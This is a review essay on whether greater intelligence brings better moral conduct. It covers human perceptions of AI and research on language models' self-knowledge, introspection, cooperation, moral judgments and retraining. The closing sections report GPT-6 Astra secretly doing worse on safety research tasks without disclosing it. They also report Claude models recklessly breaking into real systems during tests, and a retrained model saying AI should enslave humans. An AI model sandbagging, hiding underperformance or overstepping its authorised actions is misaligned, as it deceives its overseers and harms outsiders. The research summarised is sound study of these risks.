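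People rated the more intelligent AI as more moral every time. The extremely intelligent OmegaAI averaged 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.55 for the unintelligent one, but participants still thought it less moral than the average person. They also rated Tom as more moral when he was highly intelligent, with an average of 4.85, than when he was not, with an average of 4.25.

In one study, a breakthrough that raised intelligence increased participants' morality ratings by about 1.1 points for the AI but only about 0.2 for Tom, the human. We might expect the reverse, because people depend on one another and so have more selfish reasons than an AI to behave well. Myers and Everett suggest that participants saw morality as natural to humans but as something an AI would have to work out by reasoning.

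"More moral" could mean better at understanding morality, which a more intelligent AI might well be. Three of the studies therefore had separate questions about moral competence and moral motivation. Competence included knowing what people consider wrong and predicting when an act will turn out badly. Motivation included wanting to help others and avoid harm. Participants in these studies were also told to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those were.

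Participants still expected the breakthrough to improve both the AI's moral competence and its moral motivation. In one of these studies, it raised the AI's rating for moral competence by about 2.5 points on the seven-point scale and its rating for moral motivation by about 1.75. In another, Myers and Everett asked directly how much the breakthrough would change the AI. On average, people expected its moral competence to increase by 1.25 standard deviations and its moral motivation by 0.92.

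The studies' wording may have encouraged this. In at least one study, participants read a sentence that began "Given OmegaAI's high intelligence" before saying what they expected the AI to be like, which invited them to base their answers on its intelligence. One of the motivation questions was also about being unbiased and impartial, which takes skill as well as goodwill. But the expected increase in motivation was large and appeared in all three studies, so the wording probably does not explain all of it.

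The effects on trust and fear were less consistent. Myers and Everett write that greater intelligence increased trust in all their studies, but their figures show a slight fall for the chatbot that became superintelligent. Perceived danger rose in some studies, fell slightly in others and did not change in the rest. In the study that asked directly about change, people expected the breakthrough to make the AI both more trustworthy (0.78 standard deviations) and more dangerous (0.46). These answers are compatible, since a more powerful ally could do more damage if it turned against you. People who expected a greater increase in the AI's moral motivation tended to expect it to be more trustworthy and less dangerous.

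Myers and Everett worry that the belief that good behaviour comes with intelligence could become less accurate if people rely on it. It may be roughly accurate about current AI systems because companies train them to behave well. But voters and politicians who hold it may see less need to insist on that training. The studies did not test this, since participants rated imaginary AIs and made no choices about safety. Many of them also thought a more intelligent AI would be more dangerous, so they might still want precautions.

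## What language models show about ability, self-knowledge and conduct

Myers and Everett asked people about imaginary machines, but researchers can also study real language models, which differ widely in ability. They can ask every model the same questions, repeat a test hundreds of times and examine the internal activity of some models as they answer. Some studies measure ability by a model's size, its scores on standard tests or its release date. Others compare ordinary models with reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem in writing before answering. These measures usually agree, although a new small model can outperform an old large one.

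### Judging what they can do

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most could predict to some extent which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. The exception was Anthropic's Claude models, which became less overconfident and seemed to get better at predicting which tasks they would solve as they became more capable.

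The same researchers then offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The models could do about half of the tasks, so a model that accepted every contract would roughly break even. Their choices made sense given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. After some failures, several Claude models and GPT-4.5 turned down more contracts and earned more. They had mostly become more cautious, and only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. Similarly, a person may be more modest than someone else without knowing his own abilities any better.

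A language model can be highly capable and still estimate its own ability very poorly. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least an even chance of solving. They removed unsuitable problems, which left 87. The model gave itself an average chance of 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine.

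Solving nine open problems is remarkable for a system that overestimated its chances so badly. The design exaggerates the error, though, because problems selected for the model's high estimates of success will include many whose estimates were too high. The estimates were also useful for ranking the problems, since the model solved 4 of the 17 with an estimated chance of 75% or more and 5 of the other 70.

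Some studies suggest that weaker models overestimate their abilities more than stronger ones do. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested models on tasks in a computer terminal. The least overconfident model's predicted success rate was 13 percentage points above its actual rate, while a much smaller model's was 38 points too high. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) found that weaker models overestimated their programming knowledge, while stronger ones estimated theirs more accurately or even underestimated it.

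But as with people, this pattern could appear without any difference in self-knowledge. If every model expected to solve 70% of tasks, those that solved fewer would be overconfident and those that solved more would be underconfident. Difficulty also matters, since Moore (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be.

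*ConfidenceBench* (2026) avoids part of this problem by scoring how closely a model's stated confidence matches the result on each question. Across 15 models, larger ones and those that reasoned for longer generally scored better. But the model with the most accurate answers did not have the best confidence score, and newer models did not always score better than older ones. Greater ability seems to help models judge their answers somewhat, but does not guarantee that they judge them well.

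### Predicting their own behaviour

A model that is poor at estimating its success may still be able to predict some of its own behaviour. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict things such as the fifth word of an answer they had not yet written, or which side they would take in an ethical dilemma after thinking it over. The models had to reply immediately, so they could not write out the answer first and then check it.

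On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it. This suggests they used some information about themselves that an outsider lacks. GPT-5.2 could often predict that reasoning would change its first answer to a dilemma. But newer models did not consistently score higher overall. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 63%, below the much older GPT-4o at 66%.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to testing knowledge of one's own character than predicting a word does. Betley and colleagues trained models to have particular tendencies, such as choosing risky options, and the models could then describe these tendencies when asked. Many people do worse, since someone who has become reckless may be slow to admit it. However, training a model to take risks may also make it more likely to produce sentences about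 liking risk, without the model examining its own conduct.

### Reporting what happens inside them

Researchers can check some of a model's statements about itself by changing its internal state and asking whether it noticed. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic changed a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. He recorded the activations when the prompt mentioned a word such as "bread" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern that represented bread. He then added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model detected an injected thought.

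At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the word in about 20% of trials. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the word, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own output.

Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best, but ability had little relation to success among the others. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that, within a group of small models, the larger ones were generally better at detecting injections, though detection did not improve steadily with size.

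A model's ability to detect injections depends heavily on training after the first stage. Models that had only learned to predict text failed Lindsey's test, mostly because they reported injections whether or not there were any. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the ability in one open model to a later stage, in which developers train a model to favour the better of two answers. The paper also found that training a model to refuse requests can hide the ability. Removing the internal pattern behind refusals from another model raised its detection rate from 11% to 64%, and its false alarm rate from zero to 7%.

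The wording of a prompt can change the result. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, and its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9% with almost no increase in false alarms. A low score may therefore mean that a model has the information but is reluctant to report it, or has learned to deny having thoughts.

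Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the information concerns the model's own state. They added a condition in which nothing was injected and only the wording of the prompt pushed a model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection anyway. The models seemed to detect something unusual without being able to distinguish a cause inside them from one in the text.

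Singh and his colleagues could not test the Claude model that Lindsey used, and that model might do better. But they point out that a simple program could pass Lindsey's test. If it printed "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers grew too large, it would be right most of the time, but nobody would call it self-aware. Lindsey makes no claim about human-like awareness and says that failure is still the norm.

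### Cooperation and reasoning

The best-known evidence that cleverer models are more selfish comes from Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025). They compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies in several games, including a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each model played 100 times.

| Ordinary model and reasoning counterpart | Cooperation without reasoning | Cooperation with reasoning |
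|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o and o1 | 95% | 16% |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3% | 0% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100% | 96% |

Cooperation fell in every pair, but by very different amounts. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning because it uses one model with reasoning switched off and on, and there cooperation fell by only four points. The models in the other pairs may also differ in their training.

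Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps before deciding whether to contribute to a common fund. Its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33% when it reasoned in 15 steps. This too compares a model with itself, but the steps, which GPT-4o had helped write, were not neutral. In one trial, the last step included ensuring self-interest, which is close to an instruction to keep the money.

More intelligent people may also defect more in a single round, but the results from repeated play are more worrying. Over ten rounds of the common-fund game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. The o1 groups cooperated only about 20% of the time throughout, whereas the Warwick students with higher intelligence scores learned to cooperate in their repeated game. The models were told only that future interactions were uncertain, so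 planning for another round made less sense for o1 than for the students.

Results from newer models do not fit the idea that reasoning simply makes AI selfish. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Three older models without reasoning cooperated between 43% and 57% of the time, and three newer reasoning models between 52% and 57%. The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with a generous partner but only 18% with an exploitative one.

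De Melo and colleagues also tried a game in which cooperating is always best for both players. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer ones always cooperated. Some of the older models' choices in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore have reflected confusion, as some people's choices do. The newer models also had different training data and safety training, so reasoning may not explain their improvement.

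*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much cooperation between language models depends on the rules of the game. The six recent models tested, large and small, with and without reasoning, consistently defected in single-round games. They cooperated more when they could sign binding contracts, hand their decision to a mediator or play repeatedly. They mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs. Because their instructions gave them selfish goals, the results show that they understood when cooperation would benefit them, but reveal little about what they would do without such instructions.

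### Who built the model

How often a language model cooperates seems to depend more on which company made it than on its ability. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models were similarly good at coordinating and at thinking several steps ahead, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, reasoning or generation did.

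Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive generations, while among Google's it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Both companies' models became more capable during this period, so someone who studied only one company could have concluded that progress makes AI either more selfish or more cooperative, depending on the company.

Affonso found that larger models tended to cooperate more than smaller ones of the same generation. Claude's cheaper models cooperated about 40% of the time and its most capable ones about 70%. But the most capable models played only against fixed strategies, while the cheaper ones also played against other AIs, so part of the gap may come from the difference in opponents.

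The last round better shows whether a model cooperates for its own advantage, because the partner can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until the ninth round of ten and never in the tenth, as a clever egoist would. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, compared with 10 to 20% for people in similar games. Affonso suggests that Claude's models value cooperation for its own sake, which would make it a final goal, but he allows that they may not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game. De Melo and colleagues found the same contrast between companies' models. With generous partners, Claude 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected.

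### Agreeing with people about right and wrong

Larger models tend to have moral preferences closer to people's. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave 75 versions of language models thousands of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save when it must hit someone. He compared their choices with those of participants around the world in the Moral Machine, an online experiment. Size correlated at −.73 with the distance between a model's preferences and people's average preferences.

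The improvement is slow. A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to the human average, so halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Even a model that matches the average may be less moderate than people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that on questions that divide people, models often choose the same side almost every time.

Agreement with the human average is also a doubtful measure of goodness. The dilemmas include choices between saving people of high and low social status, and a model that learned to prefer an executive to a homeless man because many people do would not be morally better. The average also comes mostly from participants in Western countries. And a model's answers about what a car should do don't show how the model itself would act.

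Takemoto's results are some evidence against Myers and Everett's view that such agreement comes largely from safety training. A model's release date did not help predict its moral preferences once he accounted for its size. If better training over the years were responsible, newer models should have been closer to people than older ones of the same size. But 95% of his models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for training to change. He also chose mainly models that had already received further training, because the others often gave unusable answers, so his results cannot show how size would affect moral preferences without that training.

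### Changing conduct by training

Experiments that retrain a model are more informative, because they can change its conduct without making it much more or less capable. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. About a fifth of its answers to a set of selected questions were seriously objectionable, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no such answers.

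The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security lesson. The code was as flawed as before, so the apparent intention behind it must have made the difference. The experiment shows that a capable model's good conduct can be easy to undo. It also suggests that a model's values do not vary independently, since training in one kind of deceit made the model behave worse in general.

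Good conduct can spread in the same way. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Training them instead on cases that closely resembled the test improved their test scores but not their behaviour in separate checks.

This is a better result than professors of ethics achieve, but training may explain it. Training directly changes what a model tends to do, whereas a person can learn an argument and remain unmoved by it. A model rewarded for thoughtful advice may become more thoughtful in other situations because the training strengthened a general tendency. The experiment does not show that understanding ethics would have been enough without the training, so it does not confirm Socrates's view.

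### Two cases of capable models behaving badly

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about its GPT-6 Astra model. On matched programming tasks, the model did worse when the work was described as safety research than when it was described as research to make AI more capable, and it did not disclose that it had done worse. An earlier, less capable model showed almost no difference. Astra tended to do worse on tasks that raised ethical doubts, such as helping to teach other models to escape monitoring.

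If the doubts caused the poorer work, then moral judgement affected conduct, but the conduct was not good overall. An employee who objects to a project can refuse to do it, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. Doing the work badly in secret deceives the people who rely on it. But OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and a comparison of two models cannot show that greater ability was responsible.

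The second case involves harm to outsiders. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The instructions described everything as a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide their actions.

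People share much of the blame, because they gave the models false information and a working connection. But a careful tester who saw signs that a target was real would stop and ask. Like an intelligent person with myside bias, the models had the evidence but discounted it when it conflicted with their task. A weaker model might have been just as reckless but failed, since breaking into a real system takes skill. As with fraud, there could be fewer culprits as ability rises, but each could do more damage.

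### Separating ability from values

Companies train ability and values together, so it is hard to tell from the models they release whether ability itself improves conduct. If the most capable models on sale behave best, that may be because companies trained them more carefully, or held back others that behaved badly in tests.

Such comparisons can still show which combinations of ability and conduct exist. One capable model with bad values is enough to refute the claim that ability guarantees good conduct, and Betley and colleagues made one from an ordinary commercial model. Comparisons can also show whether a correlation holds across companies, and Affonso's evidence suggests that the one between ability and cooperation does not.

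Switching reasoning on and off in a single model comes closer to isolating the effect of ability, as comparing brothers does in studies of people. De Melo and colleagues recommend testing a model at several levels of reasoning. This would show how more reasoning affects the values a model already has, but a model that reasons for longer does not necessarily understand more.

Researchers could run a stronger test by training models of several sizes on the same text and then giving them all the same further training. The larger models might still behave better only because they had learned their trainers' lessons more thoroughly. To check this, researchers could train a second set of the same models to behave badly. If ability itself favoured good conduct, the larger models should be harder to train this way.
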